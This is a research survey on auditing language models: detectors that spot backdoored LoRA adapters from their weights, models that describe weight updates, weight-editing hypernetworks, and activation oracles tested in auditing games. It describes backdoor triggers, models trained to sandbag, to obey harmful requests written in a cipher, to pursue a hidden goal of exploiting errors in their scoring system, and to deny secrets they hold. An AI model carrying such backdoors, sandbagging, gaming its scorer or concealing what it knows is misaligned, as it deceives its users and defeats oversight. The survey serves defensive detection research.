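LoRA adapters for a single base model should be easier to read than whole networks, because they share a basis. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, often called WSD (for "weight-space detection"), takes five statistics for each of the four attention matrices at one layer. Four of the statistics use the singular values of the update, BA, to measure its size or how concentrated it is in a single direction. The fifth measures how heavy-tailed the update's entries are. A logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a score.

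A separate detector was trained for each of three model families and tested on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. All three classified every adapter correctly, but this was only a held-out test.

Their own analysis suggests that the detectors would not transfer between base models. The most informative statistic was different for each of the three families, and across adapters from all three, the base model influenced the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. Within each family, a backdoor shifted the statistics in a consistent way, but they found no signature shared by backdoored adapters in all three families.

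### Z-PEFT: withholding one thing at a time

Pitzalis and colleagues ran the most systematic study of unseen attacks on adapters. They used a public library of 13,300 adapters that covers several base models, datasets, attacks and fine-tuning methods, and withheld one of these factors from training at a time.

Their detector, Z-PEFT, also uses singular values but calculates them separately for each attention head in every layer. It represents each head's update with 16 numbers, the eight largest singular values and eight summaries of the whole set. This reduces a matrix of 16.8 million entries to 512 numbers, which Pitzalis and colleagues argue makes it harder for the detector to memorize details of a particular trigger. The classifier is again a logistic regression.

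Z-PEFT was compared with WSD and with PEFTGuard, a 2025 detector that applies a convolutional network to the raw updates. Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9986 on new adapters from 23 combinations of dataset, attack, fine-tuning method and adapter size used in training.

In the main test of unseen attacks, the detectors trained on three attacks and had to detect a fourth. All four attacks use the same news-classification dataset. Two insert text into the input, and the other two change the input's grammar or style.

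| Withheld attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Inserted rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Changed grammar | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Changed style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT's performance drops surprisingly little on these unseen attacks, perhaps partly because some of the attacks resemble each other. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a single attack, its AUROC on the others averaged 0.872 but varied a lot. A detector trained on style changes scored 0.996 on grammar changes, while one trained on grammar changes scored 0.601 on inserted rare words. Training on three attacks makes it more likely that at least one is similar to the fourth, and on average it worked about as well as training on the best single attack, which a defender could not identify in advance.

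The comparison is somewhat unfair to PEFTGuard, which might have scored higher with more training time. Its raw inputs take up about 4 gigabytes per adapter, and Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data.

### Why WSD scored 100% in one paper and near chance in another

Most of WSD's drop from 100% accuracy to an AUROC of 0.468 must be due to something other than the unseen attack. In this library, WSD scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four attacks, even when it had trained on the same attack.

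There are several possible explanations. The adapters came from a different source, modified an older and larger base model, and changed only two of the four attention matrices. Pitzalis and colleagues also describe a version of WSD that combines the matrices and produces five numbers, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues keep the matrices separate and use 20. Both versions use only layer 21. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose that layer for smaller models and found that the choice of layer matters a lot.

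So the low scores are weak evidence about how the 20-number detector would handle a new attack on its original base models. They do show that a detector can score perfectly on one collection of LoRA adapters and close to chance on another, even when the question is the same.

### Where Z-PEFT fails

Pitzalis and colleagues then trained Z-PEFT on a wider mix of adapters for the same base model, Llama-2-7B, and withheld other kinds of attack. One withheld attack came from a collection built to study toxic outputs. The training set included another attack from that collection, in a different style. Z-PEFT's AUROC on the withheld attack was 0.635. When the training set included adapters with this attack, the AUROC on new ones was 1.000. The weights therefore contained enough information to detect the backdoor, but Z-PEFT had not learned to use it from the other attacks.

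Changing the size of the adapters hurt detection far less. The inner dimension of the matrices B and A ranged from 8 to 2,048, and the AUROC never fell below 0.96 when one size was left out of training. When one fine-tuning method was left out instead, the AUROC was at least 0.992 for four of the five methods. It was 0.263 for the fifth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts during training how much of the inner dimension each matrix gets.

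This is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In 73.7% of pairs, the detector rated the clean adapter as more suspicious than the backdoored one. This can happen to a linear detector when the relationship between a feature and the label changes direction. Suppose that backdoored adapters have more concentrated updates than clean ones in the training set, but less concentrated updates under a new fine-tuning method. A detector that treats concentration as evidence of a backdoor will then rank the new clean adapters as more suspicious than the backdoored ones.

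Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.737, but only someone with labelled AdaLoRA adapters would know to do this. That person could instead add the adapters to the training set, and Z-PEFT scored 1.000 on new adapters when AdaLoRA was included in training. For a user without labels, the reversed ranking is worse than guessing because it tends to rate backdoored adapters as safer than clean ones.

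None of these experiments withheld a base model. Z-PEFT also scored at least 0.99 in held-out tests on four other base models, but each time it was trained on adapters for the same model. Its list of features depends on the number of layers and heads, so a trained detector may not fit a different model. Pitzalis and colleagues also did not test an attacker who imitates the singular values of clean adapters.

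### Training only on harmless anomalies

All the detectors above learned from examples of backdoors. Kabra and colleagues tried to do without such examples in the second phase of their work on Weight Oracles. They trained their weight-reading language model on small transformers with deliberate but harmless defects, such as dead neurons, added noise or unusually strong attention weights. The closest thing to a backdoor was a network in which a certain token pushed the output toward a certain class.

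The model learned to answer 17 questions about such defects, such as whether the attention weights are unusually large or whether the network has learned a shortcut for a specific input. To test a network for backdoors, Kabra and colleagues asked 13 of these questions, scored each answer for how suspicious it was, and averaged the scores. The model was therefore answering familiar questions about a new kind of network. The researchers, not the model, inferred from answers like "this network has an odd attention layer" that the network may have a backdoor.

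The AUROC averaged 0.93 on the most standard type of backdoor over five runs, each with 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. It was 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The table shows the results for each type in the mixture and compares the model with two simple scores that need no training.

| Type of backdoor | Language model | Score from attention weights | Overall size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
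| Standard, acts through attention | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.410 |
| Same, but disguised from simple scores | 0.822 | 0.802 | 0.396 |
| Same, but much weaker | 0.774 | 0.445 | 0.595 |
| Mostly bypasses attention | 0.744 | 0.516 | 0.475 |

The score from attention weights is slightly better than the language model on the backdoor that suits it best, but close to guessing or worse on the last two. The language model is never excellent, but it stays above chance on every backdoor, which probably makes it the better choice for an auditor who doesn't know what attack to expect. These differences are noisy, though. If the mixture also contained 50 backdoored networks, there were only about 12 of each type.

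Starting from the earlier weight-reading simulator made the detector more specialized. Its AUROC rose to 0.974 on the standard backdoor, which would have looked like an improvement if that were the only attack tested, but fell to 0.496 on the much weaker version.

The targets have only about 2,000 weights each, and every backdoor uses a single token as its trigger. Kabra and colleagues did not check whether a smaller classifier trained on the same harmless defects would do as well, so it isn't clear that the language model contributes anything. Because the language model learned to report harmless defects, it would presumably raise false alarms on clean networks that have them. I would therefore be wary of concluding that it recognizes backdoors themselves. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects statistical correlates of backdoors and seems to have learned a rule specific to the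 attention pathway.

### When backdoors are rare

Typically, half of the networks in these tests have backdoors, but the share in a public repository is presumably much lower. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so a detector with a high AUROC could still raise mostly false alarms when few networks have backdoors.

Take the threshold mentioned earlier, where Kabra and colleagues' detector catches 94% of standard backdoors but flags 20% of clean networks, and suppose that someone screens 10,000 networks, of which 100 have backdoors:

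| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,074 | 7,926 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 alarms (about 4.5%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could flag at most 94 of the 9,900 clean networks, a false-alarm rate of about 0.95%.

Most of these studies use too few clean networks to measure a rate that low. WSD raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters per model family, but a detector with a 5.8% false-alarm rate would also raise none on 50 adapters one time in 20. That detector would flag about 570 of the 9,900 clean networks. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1% would require testing it on about 300 clean networks with no false alarms, and those networks would have to resemble the ones in the repository.

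A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the example, it rules out 79% of the networks and misses six backdoors. A slower method could then examine the remaining 2,074. Reese and colleagues suggest combining defences this way, with one that needs little compute followed by one that needs more. If the second method had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 88 backdoored and 396 clean networks would remain. Two detectors that use similar weight statistics would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second method should use different evidence, as trigger inversion does.

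## Describing and producing weight updates

The adapter detectors above output a single score. An auditor who finds a suspicious adapter would also want to know what it makes the model do, and an answer in English could cover changes that nobody had built a detector for. Several groups have trained networks to give such answers, using hundreds or thousands of updates to one base model. Others have trained networks that take a correction or a description and output a weight update. Both kinds of network rely on a basis shared by updates to the same model, so few of them work on any other model.

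### Making a fine-tuned model describe its own change

In Diff Interpretation Tuning, the reader is the fine-tuned model itself plus a small adapter. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a base model many times, each time to create a known change. They then train one more LoRA adapter, A. At each training step, they add A to some of the fine-tuned models, ask a fixed question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust A to make the correct answers more likely. Because A is the same for every model, any difference between their answers must come from the fine-tuned weights. They test the method by adding A to fine-tuned models that were not used in training.

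The weights are part of the network that produces the answer, and this reader never receives them as a list of numbers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether A learns to interpret the weights or the activations the weights produce.

In the first experiment, each fine-tune makes the model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message starts with a trigger like "Your SEP code is 432". The topic and the three digits vary between fine-tunes. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 fine-tunes and tested it on another 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, Diff Interpretation Tuning averaged 4.76. Asking the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and having another model guess the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Guessing from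 20 questions that included the trigger did about as well as Diff Interpretation Tuning, but an auditor wouldn't know the trigger.

The adapter also worked on fine-tunes made somewhat differently from those in training. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the score was 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it in a random position. The training updates all had an inner dimension of 1, but the adapter could also describe updates with a larger one. On models fine-tuned with all their weights trainable, it still did well with Gemma3-4B and less well with Qwen3-4B.

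The second experiment required a whole sentence. Each of 8,860 fine-tunes used 100 invented news stories based on one headline, which the model never saw, and the adapter had to produce the headline. It trained on 8,760 of them. Goel and colleagues then tried each adapter on the other experiment's fine-tunes, with these results for Qwen3-4B:

| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
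| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Neither adapter worked well on the other kind of change. Each adapter received the question it was trained on, and another model converted its answer to the right format, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the failure. The result for Gemma3-4B was the same. These adapters work on new networks, including networks with a new type of trigger, as long as the change is of a kind they were trained on.

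They also can't reveal the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters on the hidden-topic models to output the three-digit code, and these got 0 of 100 right for each of five base models. The adapters had trained on exactly this question, so this isn't a failure to generalize. The researchers suspect the question is harder because a model only has to start doing what it was trained to do to reveal a topic, whereas finding the trigger means working backwards through whatever computation checks for it. They compare this to finding a password from its hash, but call the explanation partly speculative.

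### Training on more kinds of change

Goel and colleagues blamed the poor transfer on a training set that was too small and too uniform. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more varied training set and a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They built 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), and trained their main adapters on six or seven of the categories. They also added a second training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones.

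The resulting adapter works on some models produced with other researchers' methods. In one test, nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally otherwise. A separate model turned the adapter's answers into a list of the five most likely behaviours, which included the right one 57.8% of the time. The adapter's answers revealed that the models would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher. In another test, a model had learned 52 habits that all served the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. The adapter reported 16 of the habits but not the goal.

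Despite this gain, the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training even on models that have none of them. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, 33.0% of its answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on models with other hidden behaviours. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

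The work above concerns changes to a base model, but an auditor may also care about what the base model already does. To test whether an adapter can report this, Shenoy and colleagues used each of two models with a hidden behaviour as the base for a new set of fine-tunes. They never trained the adapter to report the hidden behaviour. It did so in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for the other, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. It is somewhat surprising that the adapter reported these behaviours at all, since it might have learned to treat anything common to all its training models as normal.

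Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important improvement over Diff Interpretation Tuning. In the Qwen3 family, adapters correctly described 37.7% of held-out behaviours on the model with 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% on the model with 14 billion. On the larger model, a very small adapter, with an inner dimension of 1 at a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. This suggests that a fine-tuned model already represents much of what it has learned in a form it can put into words, and that the adapter mainly prompts it to do so.

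### Imprint Reader

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) train a complete model, rather than an adapter, as the reader. The reader starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B, and its input is an update Δ to that model. To read the update, they add Δ to the reader's weights, ask the reader what has changed, and then remove Δ. Training changes only the reader's weights.

The updates come from 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. Facts were kept only if the model could answer questions about them after the update but not before, so a failed reading can't be due to a fact that the model never learned. The questions put to the reader come from a pool of 224 and contain no hint about the content of the update. A quarter of the training examples are controls, with either no update or random noise, for which the reader must answer that it finds nothing.

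On held-out updates, the reader rarely gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues sampled many descriptions of each update and had a language model judge them. Their measure, Pass@100, counts an update as a success if at least one of 100 descriptions is correct, and the reader succeeded on 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. An auditor would do worse, because they wouldn't know which of the 100 descriptions to believe. The reader does pick up something specific to each update. When the researchers swapped the update for another of the same type, the average loss per token of the correct description rose by 0.1255, so each token had been about 13% more likely, on average, with the right update.

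These scores are much worse than those of Diff Interpretation Tuning, but the tasks differ. Each of Goel and colleagues' adapters handles only one type of answer, either a topic or a headline. Imprint Reader has to identify whether the update contains a fact or a behaviour and then say which fact or behaviour it is, and a judge can reject a description that gets the subject right but a detail wrong.

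Chen and colleagues also use the reader to edit a model's weights, without having it generate text. Their intervention, MetaEdit, starts from a sentence that the reader might produce, such as a report that it has learned to refuse harmful requests. They compute the gradient of the reader's loss on this sentence, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the sentence more likely. If the reader has learned to associate updates with descriptions, that direction should resemble an update that causes the described behaviour. The reader began as a copy of Qwen3-14B, so its weights correspond one to one with the original model's, and the researchers can apply the gradient to the original model.

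One experiment used the gradient to choose 0.5% of the rows in the original model's matrices and set them to zero. The original model refused 57.9% of harmful requests. Zeroing rows chosen for a description of stronger refusal raised this to 64.1%, and zeroing rows chosen for weaker refusal lowered it to 55.4%. Gradients from the untrained Qwen3-14B didn't separate the two goals, so the reader's training seems to matter, although the decrease in refusals was small.

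In another experiment, they changed the weights in the direction of the gradient, using descriptions of good working habits. The score on a test of tool use rose from 41.69% to 44.60%. With a vague description, that the model had simply learned to do the task better, the score reached 43.68%, so naming specific habits accounts for less than a third of the gain. In mathematics, the edited model wrote about twice as many phrases that signal backtracking, but on one of the two tests it solved only one more problem out of 500.

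Imprint Reader can't read updates to models other than its own base model, because adding Δ to the reader makes sense only if their matrices have the same shapes and basis. A reader for a different base model would need its own training run and its own updates, about 17,000 if the training set were the same size.

### Turning a gradient into an edit

Work on producing updates began with the correction of single facts. Suppose that a language model's training data predate a change of government and it gives the wrong name for the British prime minister. One could fine-tune it on the correct answer, but training on a single example tends to overfit. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, set three tests for a better edit:

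- The model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit ("Who is the prime minister of the UK?").
- It gives the new answer to rewordings ("Who is the UK PM?").
- Its answers to unrelated questions don't change ("What team does Messi play for?").

Their editor, MEND, takes the fine-tuning gradient for the correction as its input and transforms it into a better update. A gradient has as many entries as the matrix it belongs to, which is 100 million for a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000. Even a linear editor that mapped such a gradient to the simplest kind of update would need 2 trillion weights. MEND avoids this because, for a single token, the gradient is always a product of two vectors,

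gradient = δuᵀ

where u is the layer's input and δ measures how the error changes with the layer's output. The editor is a small network that takes u and δ, 20,000 numbers in total, and outputs two new vectors ũ and δ̃ of the same sizes. The edited matrix is

W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size. For a text of several tokens, MEND computes one product for each token and adds them up.

In factored form, an edit changes the layer's output for any input x by −α(ũ·x)δ̃. The vector δ̃ sets the direction of the change, and ũ determines which inputs it applies to. A good edit needs a ũ whose dot product is large with inputs from rewordings of the question and near zero with all other inputs.

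The training loss includes the last two tests. At each step, Mitchell and colleagues sample a correction, a rewording of it and an unrelated input, then use MEND to edit the model. One part of the loss is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the rewording, and the other is small if its predictions on the unrelated input haven't changed.

On four models with 2.7 to 11 billion weights, MEND succeeded on 81% to 89% of the original and reworded inputs, compared with 55% to 87% for fine-tuning and at most 4% for an earlier learned editor. On the two question-answering models, accuracy on unrelated questions fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. But these questions were chosen at random, which makes them an easy test of whether an edit leaves other answers unchanged, because most have nothing in common with the edit. After MEND corrected one model's answer about the president of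 Mexico, the model gave the same name for the vice president.

These are held-out tests with new facts from the same dataset, and the network is always the one that the editor trained on.

### Many edits, and why editors wear out

MEND makes several corrections at once by adding up their edits. On BART-base, a small model, the success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125. By the formula above, the edit for one fact also shifts the layer's output on a question about another fact, unless ũ is perpendicular to the layer's input for that question. With hundreds of edits, these unwanted shifts accumulate and can cancel the intended ones.

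Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, replaced the sum in a method called MALMEN. For each token j, they calculate the change dⱼ that its own edit would make to the output for its own input uⱼ. They then look for a single update S that makes Suⱼ as close as possible to dⱼ for every token at once. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, with the solution

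S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The columns of U are the inputs uⱼ, the columns of D are the changes dⱼ, and λ is a learned number that keeps the update from growing too large. With 512 edits to GPT-2, least squares succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 52.2% for adding up the edits.

MALMEN could make up to 16,384 edits at once to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. With 8,192 edits, it succeeded on 99.7% of the edited questions and 92.8% of rewordings. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 25.1%, but GPT-J had no special training for those questions and probably got most of them wrong before the edits, so this figure doesn't show how much damage the edits did. MALMEN fails on facts stated in reverse. If an edit teaches a model that the capital of France is Paris, the model may still be unable to name the country whose capital is Paris.

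Editing a model repeatedly is harder than making many edits at once, because each edit produces a slightly different network. Tan and colleagues note that editors overfit to the current state of the model and need retraining after a few updates. An earlier attempt to train for repeated edits reached about ten edits. This difficulty is striking because correcting a handful of facts changes a network less than almost any fine-tune does. One remedy is to include such changes in training. According to *EMSEdit* (2025), a later method called RLEdit trains the editor on a model that changes with each edit and penalizes edits that undo recent ones.

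Editing a different model has always required training a new editor. MEND has separate weights for each matrix shape and separate scaling factors for each layer, so it may not be able to take another model's gradients as input. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) still trained MEND before using it on a new model, making one pass over a training set of edits.

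### Writing an adapter from a description

MEND needs a correct answer to start from, but a hypernetwork can instead take a description of a task, such as "solve these grade-school maths problems", and write an adapter for it. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) introduced Hypter, which did this with an earlier type of adapter. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to LoRA. Text-to-LoRA takes text as input and doesn't read a target network, but it has to learn the same relationship between words and weights as Imprint Reader, in the other direction.

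*Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026) describes a version of Text-to-LoRA, which it uses as a baseline. A language model first turns the description into a vector. For each matrix that the adapter changes, the hypernetwork combines this vector with three learned labels, which give the layer, the type of matrix, and whether to write A or B. A small shared network processes the combination, and a final linear layer outputs all the entries of A or B. Each matrix shape in the base model has its own final layer.

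There are two ways to train the hypernetwork. One is to collect finished adapters and teach the hypernetwork to reproduce them from their descriptions. With nine adapters, the copies matched the originals on their own tasks. The other is to insert each generated adapter into the base model, run the model on examples of the task, and use its errors to train the hypernetwork. On unseen tasks, the second method scored 66.3% and the first 61.8%, according to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*. One likely reason is that LoRA adapters have symmetries, so a hypernetwork trained to copy them has to learn many arbitrary details.

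The main version of Text-to-LoRA was trained on 479 tasks with Mistral-7B as the base model. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports that it averaged 67.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for a single ordinary adapter trained on many tasks together. The ordinary adapter is the same for every task, so tailoring the adapter to the task description adds only 1.4 percentage points. Most of the benefit on unseen tasks apparently comes from general practice at following instructions. The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA scored 74.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for adapters trained on each task's own data. Charakorn and colleagues found that scores on unseen tasks rise with the number of training tasks, so 479 may have been too few.

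Later hypernetworks mostly differ in the input they take. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) turns a document into an adapter that lets the model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The training targets are the model's own answers when the document is in the prompt. Other hypernetworks do the same for code repositories and for files that tell an AI agent how to carry out a task. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments.

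### Changing the base model

Like MEND, these hypernetworks each produce weight updates for one base model. The final layers of Text-to-LoRA fit only the matrix shapes they were built for, and even for another model with identical shapes, the generated updates would be in the wrong basis.

Equivariant editors can modify separately trained networks that each store a picture, for instance to thicken the strokes of a handwritten digit. The networks don't need a common starting point, because the editor handles neurons the same way whatever their order and trains on networks with many different random starts. But these networks are tiny, usually share an architecture, and all do the same job. Nobody has a comparable collection of independently trained large language models.

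Two projects from 2026 instead split the hypernetwork into a large part that several base models share and a small part for each model. One, PorTAL, learns a task once and then fits a thin layer for each new model. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this recovers about 98% of the improvement from an adapter trained from scratch, on models with up to 8 billion weights. But PorTAL has no text input, so every new task needs its own training.

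Internalizer runs a document through the base model and generates an adapter from the activations at every layer. A model-specific input layer maps the activations to a common size, and model-specific output layers map the results to the shapes of the base model's matrices. The shared trunk between them holds at least about 90% of the weights. Devine and colleagues trained the trunk on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights, then moved it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion.

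To test how much the trunk contributes, they trained three versions of the hypernetwork for the large model on 64-token documents. The adapted model had to reproduce each document, predicting every token from the correct text before it. When the old trunk was frozen and only the entry and exit layers were trained, the adapted model's accuracy passed 90%. With a hypernetwork trained from scratch for the same number of steps, accuracy stayed below 75%. So a good deal of what the trunk had learned on small models also applied to a model about a hundred times larger.

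For longer documents, Devine and colleagues then trained the whole system on the large model, which took 64 processors about three days. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% for the base model alone. The advantage was 25.9 percentage points on new documents of the training type and 17.3 points on novels, which were absent from training. It nearly vanished at 8,192 tokens, twice the length of the longest training document. At 16,384 tokens, the adapters sharply reduced accuracy, to between 22% and 25%.

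All of these tests used the instruction "Reproduce the document." A model that can recite a document can't necessarily answer questions about it, and Devine and colleagues leave training on questions to later work. The frozen trunk is good evidence that part of the skill of writing weights carries over between base models. But the entry and exit layers still had to be trained on DeepSeek, by running the model and passing its errors back through its weights, so a new base model still needs some training, though less than before.

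## Auditing games: asking new questions about activations

Training a network to read weight updates requires a separate fine-tuned model for every example, while training one to read activations requires only text, because a language model produces activations whenever it runs. This makes it practical to train one activation reader on a million examples with many kinds of question, then ask it questions its training didn't cover. Much of the evidence on new questions comes from *auditing games*, in which researchers deliberately give a model a hidden trait and test whether a method can find it.

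### From Patchscopes to LatentQA

The simplest activation readers that answer in words need no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, take vectors from a middle layer of a language model and insert them into a copy of the model, in place of a word in a prompt. For example, if the model has processed the phrase "the World Cup winner Italy", a researcher can ask about the country's currency by inserting the phrase's vectors after "The official currency of" and letting the copy continue. This is unreliable because the copy's early layers normally receive the vectors of individual words, which have a different distribution from middle-layer vectors.

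*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) reduced this mismatch by fine-tuning the copy to answer questions about inserted vectors. In one training example, the target is told "Imagine you are a pirate" and then asked "What color is the sky?" Another language model writes questions and answers about how the target will respond, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The copy, called a decoder, learns to give these answers from the target's activations. The dataset has 16,732 examples covering personas, goals, and facts stated in the prompt.

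Decoders trained on a naively built dataset often generalized poorly. Pan and colleagues suspected a shortcut, in which the decoder could recover the word "pirate" from the vectors at that word. In part of the training data, they gave the decoder only the vectors from the question about the sky. Attention carries information about the instruction forward to those vectors, so the decoder can still find the answer without copying it from the instruction.

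Pan and colleagues then asked the decoder about six relations that never appeared in its training, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Its accuracy averaged 70%, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes that had their own training data for each relation. In another test, they told the target to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the decoder's training data. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the text of the whole conversation. The decoder's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's.

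These tests cover new questions and new subjects, but the target was always the Llama model that the decoder had trained on. The questions about relations are also easier than they look. The decoder is a copy of Llama and can already name Italy's currency, so it only has to recover the word "Italy" from the vectors. Answering by reconstructing the input text, without reading anything further about the model's state, is called *text inversion*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists how well such a decoder's training generalizes as one of the method's technical challenges.

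### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues kept LatentQA's basic design but used more varied training data and much harder tests. One of their training texts is a fragment of a film review, "contains no wit, only labored gags". With Qwen3-8B as the target, the saved vectors might come from three tokens near the end, at layer 18 of 36. The oracle's prompt would then be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a negative review?", where the first three question marks are placeholders for the saved vectors. After the oracle's second layer, the vector h at each placeholder becomes

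h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

where v is the saved vector and |h| is the length of h. Training makes the answer "Yes" more likely.

For example, suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). If v were ten times as long, h′ would be the same, because only the direction of v matters. LatentQA instead replaces h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at this layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training. Adding a vector of the same length as h stopped this growth.

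The training data are of three kinds:

| Kind of data | Examples | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts (from LatentQA) | 64,000 | Open-ended questions about the target's instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification (seven datasets) | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before or just after the saved vectors |

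Context prediction needs no labelling because the answers come from the text itself. Adding it to the other two kinds improved most test results. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle trained only on activations from its own model, before the fine-tuning used in the games. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle took about ten hours on a single H100 processor.

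### Four auditing games

Three of the games come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it.

In the secret-word game, a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the fine-tuning conversations either, so the model has to infer it from the hints in them. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 such models, each with its own word. They prompted each model to reveal its word, saved the activations, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

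In the gender game, Gemma-2-9B learns to answer first-person questions, such as those about health, as if every user were a woman (or, in another version, a man). If a user asks what their gender is, it denies knowing. The oracle has to answer "Male" or "Female".

In the hidden-instruction game, Llama-3.3-70B receives an ordinary request and a second instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The model has learned to decode and follow this instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but not to reveal it. The oracle has to identify the instruction.

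The fourth game is to guess the subject of a model's narrow, harmful fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each copy and its original the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted the original's activations from the copy's, inserted the differences into the oracle, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent based on GPT-5 guessed the subject of the fine-tuning from ten of the oracle's answers, sometimes also using a conversation with the two models. Another model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

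| Game | Oracle | Best earlier interpretability method | Oracle compared with the best method that uses only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% | as good or better |
| User's gender | 97% | lower | as good or better |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% | worse |
| Harmful fine-tuning | about 2 out of 5 | about 2 out of 5 | slightly better |

The earlier interpretability methods also use activations. The best of them for the secret word and the hidden instruction was based on the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring words. The best for gender was based on sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of learned features.

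An oracle is easier to use than these methods because it needs only one question and no pipeline built for the task. But the gap between 21% and 4% may not be due only to the two ways of reading activations. In the study by Cywiński and colleagues, a small language model made a single guess at the word from each method's output, so a low score could be partly due to poor guessing by that model.

### Where prompting did better

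The best prompting method in the three secret-keeping games has the model write the user's side of the conversation. The prompt ends with an unfinished user message that is about to state the secret, such as "Yes, it's:", and the model completes it. Fine-tuning has taught the model to keep the secret when it replies as the assistant, but that training may not carry over to text it writes as the user.

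In its summary of the oracle work, Anthropic identifies the hidden instruction game as the only one in which the oracle did not achieve the best or joint-best result. This is probably because the model has learned to decode Base64. Once a prompt gets around its reluctance, the model can write out the whole instruction, whereas the oracle has to recover the exact wording from activations that may contain only the gist.

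The comparison with prompting matters more to an auditor than the one with the logit lens, because prompting doesn't require access to activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simple prompting may be enough for many practical problems. In an informal test on a model's description of a film, their oracle identified two of three false statements, and asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

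### Finding the topic without finding the harm

The score of 2 in the fourth game means that the agent named roughly the right topic, such as medicine. To score 3 or more, the agent had to recognize that something was wrong with the fine-tuning or the model. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher scores were possible, because the ordinary chat in the training mix had kept most of the models well behaved outside the harmful topic. Only the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice misbehaved more broadly, in 18% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions.

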